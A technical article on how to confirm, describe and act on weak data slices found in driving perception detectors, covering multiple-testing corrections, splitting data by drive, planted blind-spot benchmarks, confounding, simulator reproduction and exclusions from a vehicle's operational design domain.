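The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position $i$ a limit of $i \times q/m$, where $q$ is the share of false findings that the engineer will accept on average, here 5%. It finds the last row where the p-value is within its limit and keeps that slice and all those above it, in this case A and B. Without a correction, the usual limit of 0.05 would also keep C. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding. It uses a limit of 0.01 for every slice and keeps only A.

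Benjamini-Hochberg works for independent tests and for many cases where the tests' errors tend to go in the same direction, as they often do when slices share objects. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but divides every limit by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For five slices the divisor is 2.28, so B would fail.

The reported miss rates should also come from the confirmation set. Slice A's rate there is 30%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 43%. The engineer should report all five slices, because listing only those that passed would favour lucky results again.

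If the engineer tested the slices on the discovery set instead, the correction would have to cover all 162 rules. With a Bonferroni correction, a slice would then need 16 misses out of 60 to pass, compared with 11 for a single slice chosen in advance and tested on new data. This correction is doubtful for clustering because an algorithm that draws its boundaries around the errors has no fixed list of candidates to count.

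Splitting the data makes weaknesses harder to confirm. If a slice has 60 objects, an even split leaves only about 30 for confirmation. With a normal miss rate of 10%, the slice needs at least seven misses out of 30 to pass an uncorrected test. A slice with a true miss rate of 20% would have that many only 39% of the time, so a failed confirmation may just mean that the sample was too small.

The confirmation set also loses its value if the engineer keeps adjusting rules in response to its results. Abrecht and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning competitions, where repeated evaluations gradually leak information about a withheld test set.

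### What confirmation removes in practice

In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) measured how many discovered subgroups survive this kind of test. They randomly split each of several tables of personal and financial records into four equal parts, for training a classifier, finding subgroups, testing significance and evaluating the results. To test a subgroup, they drew 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance from the third part. The p-value was the share of these sets on which the classifier did at least as badly as on the subgroup. They then applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for multiple testing.

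The table shows results for one performance measure, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The basic search used only performance, while the weighted search also favoured large subgroups with balanced classes and penalised redundant rules.

| Dataset | Rows | Significant, basic search | Significant, weighted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 1 of 5 | 99 of 100 |
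| Adult | 48,842 | 0 of 5 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 0 of 5 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 0 of 5 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 41 |

Only one of the 25 top subgroups from the basic search passed. These subgroups contained 22 to 29 people on average, close to the minimum of 20, so some may have reflected real weaknesses but been too small to confirm them.

An engineer could adapt this test to detection by drawing random sets of pedestrians that match the slice in distance. If the slice's miss rate is still unusually high compared with these sets, distance alone doesn't explain it.

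Some methods, such as SliceFinder, build the correction into the search. *Robust subgroup discovery* presents SSD++, an algorithm that adds a rule only if doing so shortens the combined description of the rules and the data. A more complicated rule takes longer to describe, so it needs stronger evidence.

When there is too little data to split, a method from clinical trials may help. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) repeats the selection under random perturbations of the data to correct the estimated effect and widen the interval around it. The method's strongest guarantee requires a fixed list of candidates, so it suits rule searches better than clustering.

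### Why each drive must stay on one side

Driving data violates the assumption, used in the calculations so far, that every object is a separate piece of evidence. A camera may record the same half-hidden pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames. If an engineer assigns frames to the two sets at random, about ten go to each, and the apparent confirmation of the weakness comes from the same person.

This mistake happens in industry. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner describes pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. All images from a drive should instead go into the same set.

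Even with a correct split, repeated views of the same objects make the sample smaller than it looks. If $n$ objects come in groups of $m$, and misses within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For six pedestrians in ten frames each, $n$ is 60. The effective sample size is 10.9 if the correlation is 0.5 and 6 if it is 1. With a correlation of 1, the detector misses each pedestrian either in all ten frames or in none, so the worst of the 162 slices shows a miss rate of 50% or more in 92% of searches, although the true rate is still 10%.

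*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) compared detections across similar video frames and found that up to 17% were inconsistent on average. The correlation between a detector's results on similar frames is therefore below 1, but an engineer should estimate it from the recordings instead of assuming independence.

Resampling whole drives avoids the need for a formula. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) do this in *Don't Test Where You Trained* for models that plan a car's path from sensor data. They draw drives at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this 2,000 times to get a 95% interval. An engineer could also repeat the slice search on each resample and count how often a rule returns to the top five.

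One of their results shows how a few drives can produce a convincing finding. They trained a camera-based model called LTF on two versions of the data and compared the two resulting models in places that appeared in neither training set. One model's driving score, out of 100, was 2.8 points higher. The interval for this difference excluded zero, and the difference had the same sign in all nine pairings of training runs. But without about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, it shrank to 0.2 points. An engineer should therefore also check how many drives and vehicles contribute to a slice.

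Separate drives can still pass through the same place. In the benchmark that Poh and colleagues studied, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They compared models trained on the original data with models trained on data from other areas, using scenes outside both training sets. On scenes where a drive in the original training data had passed the same spot in the same direction, one model, DiffusionDrive, scored 6.9 points higher when trained on the original data. On other scenes, it scored only 0.7 points higher.

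Perception models may also do better in familiar places. When Poh and colleagues separated the nuScenes data by location, the mean average precision of a model that also detects objects fell from 0.418 to 0.328. The test scenes also differed, so location may not explain the whole drop. If a detector has learned the places in the discovery set, the search for slices can miss weaknesses that appear on new streets.

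*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) recommends separating sets by geographic distance where possible. Abrecht and colleagues note that Cityscapes already assigns each city to a single set.

### Tests with planted blind spots

Confirming a returned slice shows whether it is real, but not how many weaknesses the search missed. To measure both, Plumb and colleagues trained image classifiers to have known weaknesses, which they call blind spots.

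One experiment used simple synthetic images of squares, rectangles, circles and text, with six to eight features that varied, such as colour and texture. Each classifier predicted whether an image contained a square. It had one to three blind spots, each defined by a combination of five to seven feature values. In the training data, every image in a blind spot had the wrong label. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy outside the blind spots and almost 0% inside them, which made other coherent weaknesses unlikely.

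Four methods searched test images for the blind spots of 100 such classifiers and returned up to ten slices each. A slice counted as correct if at least 80% of its images came from one blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if its correct slices together covered at least 80% of it. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of slices that match no blind spot.

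Plumb and colleagues also planted blind spots, such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", in classifiers for everyday photographs from COCO. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for this test.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
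| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Barlow uses a decision tree, and the other three are the clustering methods described earlier. The best method missed more than half of the blind spots in photographs, even with the lower thresholds.

The false discovery rates make the method look better than it is, because Plumb and colleagues calculated them only for classifiers where the method had found at least one blind spot, and only over the highest-ranked slices needed to reach its discovery rate. They couldn't calculate these rates for photographs because a classifier trained on real images may also have weaknesses that nobody planted.

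The planted weaknesses were also extreme. Just 5 of 50 classifiers learned all their intended weaknesses when Plumb and colleagues mislabeled only 30% of the images in each blind spot, and none did when they left these images out of training. A detector that misses 30% of partly hidden pedestrians has a much weaker pattern of errors than a classifier that is wrong almost every time, so these methods may find even fewer real weaknesses.

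When a classifier had two or three blind spots instead of one, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Discovery rates also fell on photographs. The methods often failed because they merged several blind spots into one slice. Of the images in blind spots that PlaneSpot failed to find, 57% were in merged slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues inspected the ten classifiers where PlaneSpot merged most. In eight of them, a person could easily see the separate groups in PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the embedding contained the necessary information but the clustering step failed to separate the groups.

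This matters for driving because a detector probably has more than three weaknesses. A confirmation set won't catch the merging either, because a slice that combines cyclists at night with pedestrians behind parked cars will pass if the detector does badly on both.

### How much the settings and the embedding matter

Plumb and colleagues chose the main setting of each method on a separate group of 20 synthetic classifiers. The differences were large.

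| Method and setting | Values tried | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight, minimum slice size | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 49%, 88%, 88%, 48% |
| Domino, weight on errors ($\gamma$) | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 48%, 72%, 70%, 60% |
| PlaneSpot, weight on confidence | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 57%, 95%, 88%, 87% |
| Barlow, maximum tree depth | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 7%, 27%, 43%, 48% |

Doubling Spotlight's minimum size from 2% to 4% lowered its score by 40 percentage points. Minimum sizes of 1% and 2% gave the same average score, but their results differed on broad and narrow blind spots, so a single value may not find every weakness in a detector. The number of slices also influences the results, and *CB-SLICE* observes that users often choose it by rule of thumb.

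An engineer can't tune settings this way on a real detector because its weaknesses are unknown, but they can plant a weakness without retraining it. Siegl and colleagues picked a random subgroup of 54 people and reversed the sign of the classifier's scores for them. Their search ranked this subgroup at the top when it used the performance measure from the table of significance results. With two other measures, none of the top ten subgroups overlapped with it by more than 0.1. An engineer could similarly mark 30% of the pedestrians with umbrellas as missed and check which settings recover this group.

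Changing the embedding can matter as much as changing the settings. When Plumb and colleagues replaced Domino's CLIP embedding with the classifier's last layer, Domino's discovery rate on synthetic images rose from 64% to 80% and its false discovery rate fell from 7% to 2%. In earlier tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, CLIP was the better choice for photographs. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which look more like photographs than like the coloured squares in the synthetic images.

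A slice that disappears with another embedding may still be real, because the second network may not represent the attribute that defines the slice, such as occlusion. The disappearance is much weaker evidence against the slice than a normal miss rate in the confirmation set. Zhang and colleagues avoid embeddings and report that GH-ESD's trend test gives stable results across a broad range of settings.

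### Retraining the detector

A detector's average score barely changes between training runs. In *Order Matters* (2026), four detectors trained with three seeds each had mean scores of about 49 to 53 points of average precision on COCO, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points.

Results on particular conditions can vary much more than overall results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models that differed only in their random seed behaved differently on tests of specific conditions. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a later essay that recounts this research, reports that the variation was sometimes ten times as large as on the ordinary test set, for example in how sensitive image classifiers were to pixelation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that predictions changed most for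 the groups with the least data, which suggests that results on rare road conditions may also be unstable.

The best check is to train several copies of the detector and measure the same fixed slice in each. If the miss rate is high every time, the cause is probably the training data, the type of network or the difficulty of the condition. If it is high in only one copy, retraining may remove the weakness, but another may appear elsewhere. For the same reason, a lower miss rate on a slice in one retrained detector is weak evidence that the new training data fixed the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows for medical images that variation between seeds means stronger evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

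No published driving study appears to measure whether automatically discovered slices persist across new recordings, new seeds and retraining. Gannamaneni and colleagues used one pre-trained model for each driving dataset. Yu and colleagues scored their slices on separate data, but only in the benchmark with planted weaknesses.

Poh and colleagues made a related measurement on groups of scenes they defined themselves. With three training runs on each version of the data, DiffusionDrive's advantage ranged from 6.4 to 7.3 points on the 6,769 scenes near a training drive, and from −0.4 to 2.2 points on the other 1,172. The range was almost three times as wide for the smaller group, but for LTF the two groups varied about equally.

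The closest evidence that discovered slices are stable comes from *HiBug2*, where the worst slices of the four KITTI detectors overlapped heavily. This suggests that some weaknesses don't depend on one training run or even one type of network. But all four detectors saw the same images, so the result can't show whether the same slices would underperform on another drive.

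## Stating correctly what a slice contains

A clustering method returns a set of images, but an engineer needs a statement about the detector, such as "it often misses pedestrians with umbrellas". That statement applies to all pedestrians with umbrellas, including those outside the slice, so it can be false even if nearly everyone in the slice has an umbrella.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of the 5,000 pedestrians in a test set, and a clustering method returns a slice of 20 pedestrians with 16 misses. Eighteen of the 20 carry umbrellas, compared with 400 of the 5,000 in the whole test set.

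| Pedestrians with umbrellas | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Outside the slice | 382 | 9 | 2.4% |
| All | 400 | 24 | 6% |

The description "pedestrians carrying umbrellas" fits 90% of the slice, yet the detector finds such pedestrians about as well as it finds pedestrians in general. The method selects for misses, so it picked out the few umbrella carriers the detector missed, perhaps because they held the umbrella low enough to hide their heads.

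Write $D$ for fitting the description, $S$ for belonging to the slice and $e$ for a miss. Then

$$p(e|D) = p(S|D)\,p(e|D,S) + \big(1-p(S|D)\big)\,p(e|D,\neg S)$$

which here is 0.045 × 83% + 0.955 × 2.4% = 6%. Someone who looks only at the slice can see the 83%, but not the 2.4% or the fact that the slice holds just 4.5% of all umbrella carriers. A better fit would hardly help. If all 20 members of the slice carried umbrellas, the slice would still hold only 5% of the 400.

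### What people read into a slice

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested how often people describe a slice correctly. The model was a network that reports which kinds of object appear in an everyday photograph. The study used photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and counted an error whenever the network failed to report the object.

Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that sampled errors at random each produced 20 slices, four per object. Fifteen computer science students described 12 slices each, so every slice got three descriptions. For each slice, a student saw 20 images with the errors marked, described a single group that fitted as many of the images as possible, and selected the images that matched the description.

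To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find the 80 photographs of the same object that were most similar to the description, and kept up to 40 that fitted it. They counted the description as correct if the network recognised the object at least 20 percentage points less often in these photographs than in the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They left out 44 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 fitting photographs for each. Of the other 136, 51% were correct.

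The researchers repeated the check in two other ways. First, they compared the photographs that fit the description with all photographs of the object. Then they made the same comparison but changed the search to rank photographs by how much better they matched the description than they matched the object's name alone.

| Source of the slice | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, changed search |
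|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino did significantly better than random errors in all three checks, but PlaneSpot did not in any. The order of the methods is stable across the checks, though the share of correct descriptions varies. For Domino, it ranges from 53% to 89%, depending only on how the researchers checked.

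Even these figures may be too favourable, because the photographs for the check came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched and could include errors from the slice itself. If 8 of 20 fitting photographs were such errors, the network would score only 60% on the 20 even if it recognised the object in the other 12.

On average, descriptions fitted 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. For Domino and PlaneSpot slices, descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. The rank correlation was 0.06, and 60% of descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. With about 85 descriptions, this rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

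The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one they all recognised as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. The true disagreement may be larger, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

Some of the disagreement may come from the instruction to describe a single group. In a pilot study without that instruction, people often described two groups joined by "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. If an algorithm has merged two weaknesses into one slice, three careful people who must each name one group can still disagree.

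### Why another study found five images enough

A study of SAFE, the method that clusters failing images by appearance, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) asked 19 doctoral students what the images in a cluster had in common. The clusters came from three models that classify gaze direction, eye openness and head pose in simulated images. Each student saw 5 images from one cluster, 10 from another and 15 from a third.

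With 5 images, 17 of the 19 students (89%) gave the right answer, compared with 16 (84%) with 10 images and 14 (74%) with 15. These differences aren't statistically significant. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that 5 images per cluster are enough. An engineer who followed this advice would inspect between 1% and 26% of the failing images, depending on the model.

The students ticked statements on a prepared list, such as "The eyes are looking between top right and top centre". This was easier than the task in the other study, where students had to think of the condition themselves and write a description. Attaoui and colleagues had derived the list from simulator settings that they expected to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes or a head turned so far that part of the face is hidden. They hadn't planted these causes in the models, but they had chosen the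 possible answers in advance.

The two studies also define "correct" differently. For Attaoui and colleagues, an answer was correct if it matched a simulator setting that the images in the cluster shared. They didn't measure how often the model fails across all images with that setting. For the slice of 20 pedestrians, "carries an umbrella" would be wrong by the standard of *Where Does My Model Underperform?* but correct by Attaoui and colleagues' standard.

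So the results are compatible. Five images may be enough to show what a group of failures has in common, at least when the possible answers are known, but failing images alone cannot show how often the model succeeds on images that fit the same description.

### Measuring everything that fits the description

The direct remedy is to find all the data that fits the description, whether or not the model failed on it, and measure the error rate again. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* calls this semantic data slicing and presents SemSlicer, a tool that does it for text:

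1. The user writes a criterion, which can be a single word.
2. A language model turns it into a yes-or-no question and refines the wording, with the user's help if wanted.
3. The tool picks some items from the dataset, has a language model label them as examples, and generates more examples if needed.
4. A language model answers the question for every item in the dataset.

Developers rarely check descriptions this way. The SemSlicer paper reports 17 kinds of slice in the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations. Nearly all relied on existing labels or simple computations such as text length.

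A vision-language model can label each pedestrian in driving images, and an engineer can then adjust the result to account for wrong labels, as in the Systematic Weakness Detector. Labelling everything is slower than searching for the closest matches, but a search can bias the error rate. The network in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* recognised broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". CLIP probably ranks clear, typical views higher, and these are also easier for the network to recognise. A search for "pedestrian with an umbrella" could likewise return mostly unobstructed people and make the detector look better than it is.

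The description also has to be precise enough that two people would pick the same images. To check "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the researchers wrote down that the image must show a person, and that either a person must be holding food or the giraffe must have food in its mouth. They applied such rules without knowing which images the network had got wrong. Otherwise, someone could define the slice to fit the errors, for example by counting a half-closed umbrella only if the detector missed the person.

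If labelling all the data that fits a description is too expensive, labelling a small random sample of it is often enough to expose a bad description. In a random sample of 20 of the 400 umbrella carriers, we would expect about one miss, compared with 16 among the 20 people in the slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* similarly recommends tools that show users evidence against their description, since most tools retrieve the examples most similar to those that suggested it. The final error rate should still come from a separate confirmation set.

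### Separating conditions that occur together

A description can pass this check and still name the wrong condition. Suppose that in 2,000 recorded pedestrians, night and wet roads usually occur together:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 of 1,500 missed (4%) | 2 of 50 missed (4%) |
| Night | 7 of 50 missed (14%) | 56 of 400 missed (14%) |

The detector misses 12.9% of pedestrians on wet roads and 4.3% on dry ones. The statement "the detector does worse on wet roads" is therefore true of these recordings, and it would probably hold in a confirmation set from the same region. But when day and night are considered separately, the road surface makes no difference. The overall rates differ because more of the wet-road pedestrians were recorded at night, when the detector does worse. An engineer who believed the statement might record more wet roads in daylight, which would do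 little for the detector. The statement would also not hold in a city with dry nights.

Statisticians call this confounding. Wet roads look harmful because they tend to occur in darkness, which raises the miss rate. Comparing wet and dry roads at the same time of day corrects for this, but the comparison is imprecise when a combination is rare. Dry nights, for example, had 7 misses among 50 pedestrians, so the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from 7% to 26%. If every recorded night had been wet, no calculation could separate the two conditions, and someone would have to record dry nights.

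With five or ten attributes, most combinations contain too few pedestrians for such a table. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) instead pairs a pedestrian with the most similar one who differs in a given property. This approximates the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if that property had been different for the first pedestrian.

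They used the driving simulator Carla, which fills its streets with copies of a limited number of 3D human figures. A segmentation model did worse on some figures than on others, and the question was whether the figures themselves were the cause. To compare two figures, the method works as follows:

1. It takes each pedestrian $x_i$ from the figure with fewer pedestrians.
2. Among the pedestrians with the other figure, it finds the one, $y_i$, most similar in distance, visibility, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position.
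3. It discards the pair if the two are still too different.
4. It averages the difference in performance $P$, here the IoU between the predicted and true outlines, over the remaining $m$ pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(x_i) - P(y_i)\big]$$

The table compares the two weakest figures with the four strongest. A positive gap means that the model did better on the strong figure.

| Weak figure | Gap in average IoU | Gap after matching |
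|---|---|---|
| Number 9 | 0.16 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Number 23 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

Both figures looked equally weak before matching. For number 9, matching almost removes the gap, so the model probably did badly on this figure because it happened to appear in harder situations. The results for the strongest figure support this, since its pedestrians had an average IoU of 0.38 when they resembled those of number 9 and 0.62 otherwise. For number 23, the gap grows slightly after matching, so more training images of that figure might help.

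Matching can only adjust for recorded attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues, for example, had none for lighting or background. Matching can also adjust for too much. Children cover fewer pixels than adults at the same distance because they are smaller. Pairing a child with adults who cover equally few pixels, perhaps because they are further away, removes part of the effect that the engineer wants to measure.

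The test also provides little information about missed pedestrians, because Gannamaneni and colleagues kept only pedestrians with an IoU above zero. It covers a single simulated town, and the analysis appears to use the model's training images.

Another way to change one property is to edit the image and run the detector again. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tests whether segmentation models recognise what they outline, using images edited so that one attribute of an object changes while the object stays identifiable. To test the umbrella description, an engineer could remove umbrellas from images of missed pedestrians and add them to images of detected ones. If umbrellas cause misses, the detector should find more pedestrians after the first edit and fewer after the second.

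Image editors sometimes change more than the user asked for. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for this. One model locates the object that should change, another traces its outline, and a program accepts the edit only if the image changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. This check works for edits to an umbrella but not for turning night into day, which changes every pixel. The edited region can also confuse a detector because it looks artificial. Replacing each umbrella with another generated umbrella would show how many misses come from the editing alone.

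### Reproducing a slice in a simulator

A simulator can vary night and wet roads independently, and its settings record what each image contains. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) use this to describe failures on real photographs. Their method, SEDE, works as follows:

1. HUDD, the clustering method based on heatmaps of neuron relevance, groups the real images on which a network fails.
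2. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm looks for simulator settings that produce varied images resembling the cluster. It starts with random settings, then repeatedly combines and alters them and keeps the best.
3. A second search looks for a similar image on which the network fails, for each image from the first search. A third looks for an image as close as possible to each failure on which the network succeeds.
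4. A rule-learning program called PART finds the settings that separate the failures from the successes.
5. The simulator produces new images that follow the rules, and developers use them to retrain the network.

A simulated image counts as resembling a cluster if its heatmap $h_i$ is no further from the heatmap $h_m$ of the cluster's most central image than the furthest member of the cluster $C$ is:

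$$\frac{d(h_i, h_m)}{\max_{j \in C} d(h_j, h_m)} \le 1$$

The link between the photographs and the simulator therefore depends on the network using similar neurons for both. A person might not see the same condition in the two.

In simplified form, one of the example rules is that a network classifying the pose of a driver's head fails if the head points upwards by more than 10° and is either turned sideways by more than 50.34°, or turned sideways by at least 13.34° and tilted by more than 60°. The first case makes sense because one eye is then barely visible. The second is less useful because few drivers tilt their heads that far.

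Unlike the rest of the rule, the upward angle is there because SEDE adds back every setting that PART left out, using the lowest and highest values among the failures as limits. PART can leave out the angle because the third search produces successes that closely resemble the failures, so both groups may consist of people looking up. Adding settings back this way can make a rule too narrow. If 25 failures are spread evenly over an irrelevant setting, their range covers about 92% of its possible values on average. With ten such independent settings, the combined limits would cover only about 45% of the conditions they should.

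Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks for sensing inside the car. Two classify head pose, each trained with a different simulator, and one locates points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. For each rule, they generated 500 images that satisfied it and compared the network's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on random simulator images.

| Network | Rules | Accuracy, random images | Average accuracy inside the rules | Lowest and highest |
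|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 7 | 87.0% | 50.0% | 6.2%, 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 10 | 85.2% | 49.2% | 34.0%, 66.6% |
| Facial points | 9 | 43.2% | 26.0% | 2.0%, 39.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower on images that matched the rule than on random images. Fahmy and colleagues summarise the result as an average drop of at least 30 percentage points. This is right for the two head-pose networks, which dropped 37 and 36 points, but the facial-point network dropped only 17. It was already wrong on most random images, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The average drop over all 26 rules is just under 30 points.

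These figures show that the rules describe weak regions of the simulator. Fahmy and colleagues didn't test the rules directly by collecting real photographs that fit them and measuring accuracy, but their retraining results provide indirect evidence. Retraining with images generated from the rules raised accuracy on real photographs from 80% to 86% for facial points, and from about 51% to 56% and 70% for the two head-pose networks. Retraining with the same number of random simulator images gave 77%, 44% and 56%, so the rules seem to capture something about the real failures.

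The real photographs used to test the head-pose networks all showed the same person. Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network three times and kept the version that performed best on the test photographs, which makes all the retrained networks look somewhat better than they are.

SEDE also takes a lot of computing time. The three searches took 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more detailed one. SEDE can also reproduce only what the simulator can draw. HUDD had found 31 clusters, but the first search produced no matching images for four of them, and the second search found no failures for one other. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the network failed on that cluster because the person was wearing jewellery, which their simulator doesn't include.

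## Deciding whether a slice can be excluded from the operating domain

Once an engineer has correctly described a slice and confirmed on separate drives that the detector misses too many pedestrians in it, one response is to keep the vehicle out of that condition. This only works if a person or system can tell when the condition applies, which is not possible for many slices that pass every statistical check.

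### Five tests for an exclusion

A slice can become an exclusion from the operational design domain (ODD) if it passes five tests:

1. It describes the driving situation, such as the road, the weather or the time, and not a person or object that may appear anywhere.
2. An engineer can write it in the terms that an ODD uses.
3. The vehicle or its operator can recognise it in time, without relying on the model that fails in it.
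4. The system performs better in the driving that remains.
5. The lost service is acceptable.

This list is a synthesis and doesn't come from any one standard. Tests 2 and 3 follow closely from published definitions of an ODD and of ODD monitoring. The others are inferred from the purpose of an exclusion.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats an operational design domain (ODD) specification as a finite list of statements about the vehicle's surroundings, each comparing one attribute with a value, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". Standards such as ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 supply the attributes. A SliceLine rule has almost the same form, so an engineer can translate it directly if its attributes appear in the standard. SEDE's rules about the angle of a driver's head could not be translated this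 way, because the head is not part of the vehicle's surroundings.

Slices that combine conditions, such as rain at night, need more care. A list of single-attribute statements that must all hold can exclude all night driving or all rain, but it can't exclude only rain at night. That requires a statement with an "or", such as "the vehicle may drive if it is day or if it is dry". Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that one detailed framework for describing ODDs can't handle limits on combinations of parameters.

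The SAE definition lets an ODD require the presence or absence of certain traffic characteristics, so it allows conditions about people. Shakeri's example is a system that may only drive on motorways where pedestrians are prohibited. The formal version of this condition is an attribute that is true whenever a pedestrian is on the road at a given time and place. Only the legal version can limit where a vehicle drives, because a map shows where pedestrians are prohibited, but only a working detector can show whether one is there anyway.

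Approved ODDs seem to follow this pattern. California's legal definition lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions, and allows "other domain constraints". Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the ODD that the state approved for its driverless taxis in November 2025. It included all roadway types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excluded was widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo could also restrict its vehicles at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. All these conditions concern where, when or how fast the vehicle drives.

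Excluding a slice relies on the system recognising in time that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). According to ISO 34503, as quoted by Shakeri, ODD monitoring is essential because the system has to decide when to make a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, or ask a driver to take control. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 19 practitioners at five companies, lists detecting when a vehicle enters or leaves its ODD among the field's challenges.

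How much warning the vehicle needs depends on the manoeuvre it has to make. A car travelling at 105 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 15 seconds and 210 metres to stop. Once stopped on a motorway, the car is itself a hazard. A map or forecast can give the operator hours of warning, while a camera may give only a few seconds.

The information should also come from a source other than the failing model. Conventional safety monitors compare several independent sources, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is difficult for computer vision because neural networks have no straightforward substitute. A clock, a rain sensor or a message from the fire service therefore adds more than a second network processing the same image.

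Excluding a condition should lower the risk in the driving that remains, and a lower miss rate outside the condition isn't enough to show that it will. Abrecht and colleagues give the usual safety definition of risk as exposure multiplied by severity, and an exclusion can change both. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians on motorways and 4% on city streets, and a vehicle passes 0.01 pedestrians per kilometre on motorways and 5 on streets. Moving a trip from the motorway to the streets raises the number of missed pedestrians per kilometre from 0.003 to 0.2, nearly 70 times as many. The exclusion may still be right, because a collision at motorway speed is far more likely to be fatal.

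The ODD definitions above don't specify how much service an operator should give up to exclude a slice. That is a judgement for the company and its regulator, and it depends on what passengers would do without that service.

### Sorting six slices

The table shows the results of the tests that don't need measurements. Its slices for hidden pedestrians, dark skin and dark clothing resemble those that the Systematic Weakness Detector reported on BDD100K and Cityscapes.

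| Slice | Describes the situation | Fits ODD terms | Recognisable without the detector | Possible exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden pedestrians | No | No | No | No |
| Pedestrians with dark skin | No | No | No | No |
| Pedestrians in dark clothing | No | No | No | No |
| Rain at night | Yes | Yes, as a combination | Yes, with a clock and a rain sensor or forecast | Yes |
| Heavy smoke | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, with outside information or a separate sensor | In part |
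| A mapped road type, such as freeways | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a map | Yes |

Rain at night still has to pass the other two tests. The engineer needs enough dry nights and wet days in the data to show that the combination, rather than darkness alone, causes the misses. The operator also has to decide what to do when rain starts mid-trip. Suspending new trips before forecast rain is easier than ending trips as soon as rain starts, but it also loses some dry driving time.

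### Why some slices can't be avoided

A slice can contain a small share of pedestrians and still turn up in most scenes. If 14% of pedestrians are partly hidden, and each is hidden independently of the others, the share of scenes with $n$ pedestrians that contain at least one hidden person is

$$1 - 0.86^{\,n}$$

This gives 53% for five pedestrians, 78% for ten and 95% for twenty. An exclusion that applied whenever a hidden pedestrian was present would stop the vehicle in most busy streets, even if the vehicle could somehow recognise every hidden pedestrian.

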